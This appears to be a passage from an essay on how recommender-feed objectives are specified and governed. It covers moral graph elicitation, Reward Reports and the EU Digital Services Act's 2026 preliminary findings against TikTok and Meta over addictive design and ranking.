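Even people invited to help design a feed have to express what they want in some form, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) argues that the usual forms leave out too much. A preference, for example, records that a person ranks A above B but not why. Someone who puts her career before her family may be acting from ambition or giving in to pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. Economists have proposed ignoring choices that result from addiction or mistaken beliefs. But deciding which choices are distorted requires a view about what is good for people, which preferences can't provide.

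A record of preferences also makes moral arguments look like differences in taste. One group may defend free speech because it helps people discover the truth, and another may want to limit harmful speech to protect dignity. They can examine each other's reasons and perhaps change their minds, but the record contains only two opposite rankings.

The other common way to specify what is good is in plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful". Text can include reasons, but it leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the material. Statements from the public have a further problem. A slogan such as "Family Values" may express something a person cares about or just the side she is on.

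Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. The models would also need a way to distinguish values from cravings, fashions and slogans. Edelman and colleagues compare this to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence without dictating its content. They hope such models would preserve a wish for meaningful connection as it passes through a company. At present, companies turn that wish into an engagement metric, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue.

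The main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Someone who begins with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" may end up describing chances for the girl to talk to mentors she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. Their judgements form a graph, and the values that rank highest are the ones that other values lead towards. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

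That is an impressive level of agreement on such a subject, but agreeing that a process is fair doesn't make its result right. The method also gets some of its agreement by setting aside statements people disagree on. A believer might say that obeying scripture is her value, and that an interviewer who translates it into "access to mentors" has replaced it with something milder. The chatbot may also suggest the answers it later records, a danger the paper raises about plain text. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and the abortion study concerned a chatbot's replies. Nobody has yet shown that values in this form can be used to rank a feed.

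Of these methods, classifiers and bridging have the clearest record of use on large platforms, and in both cases the company chose the goal. The methods that would give people outside the company the most control have had the smallest trials.

### A public record of the objective

People who have no part in choosing an objective could at least find out what it is. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a format for this. A Reward Report sets out what a system optimises, why its designers chose that quantity, whom it affects and how they will know if it goes wrong. The designers update the report whenever they change the system and keep a log of earlier versions. Other documents describe a model only once, at its release, but a system that keeps learning from its users can change a great deal afterwards. The researchers wrote sample reports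 for several systems, including the film recommender MovieLens and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

Such a log could have helped Facebook with its "meaningful social interactions" formula. An entry for January 2018 would have stated the formula's purpose, and might have listed angry comments as a known risk and named a survey to detect them. If the survey results were bad, staff would then have had a written reason to reconsider the formula. Anyone reading the log in 2020 could have checked whether the company was still serving that purpose or only protecting the measure.

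A Reward Report depends on the company's candour. X published its code without the values of the weights, and a Reward Report could be just as selective. Disclosing exact weights would also help publishers who want to exploit them. A company could reduce that problem by giving the full report to auditors and a less detailed one to the public.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Platforms run by all but the smallest companies must explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommender systems, and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess the risks that their design creates for society, including risks to elections, public debate, children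 and mental health. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, such as changing the algorithm, and must pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

The Act works more like a constraint than an objective, since a company may pursue engagement as long as it deals with the resulting risks. How strict the constraint is depends on what the Commission accepts as dealing with them, and it began to spell this out in 2026.

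In February the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the law. It said features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

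These demands concern the way the app presents videos. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a pause between videos gives system 2 a chance to decide whether to leave. But the ranking system could still favour whatever best persuades people to keep watching after the pause.

On 6 November the Commission issued a preliminary finding on the ranking itself, reported in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, that the "For You" feed can lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Repeated exposure to videos about sadness or body image, for example, could worsen anxiety or an eating disorder. The Commission judged TikTok's safeguards ineffective. TikTok again rejected the findings and said that it gives users direct control over what they see.

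The Commission's suggestions to TikTok come close to rewriting the algorithm's objective. According to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, a Romanian news report, the Commission found that the feed kept recommending similar videos even after users had indicated that they weren't interested. It suggested that TikTok stop using watch time to recommend videos and give more weight to users' stated preferences. It also wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly and make the controls easier to find.

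Dropping watch time from a feed's ranking might change less than the Commission hopes. Tencent's experiment with reward weights suggests that a feed optimized for likes and other interactions can still keep people watching, although that system still gave watch time some weight. A rule about inputs is easy to check, but platforms would find it harder to evade a rule about results, such as how many teenagers see a long run of videos about dieting.

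As of 6 November 2026, all these findings were preliminary, and the companies could still contest them before any final decision. The findings concern harm to the apps' users, especially children. The DSA also covers harm to public debate, but to prove that a feed had caused such harm, a regulator would need evidence of effects estimated at a few hundredths of a standard deviation in the largest experiments.
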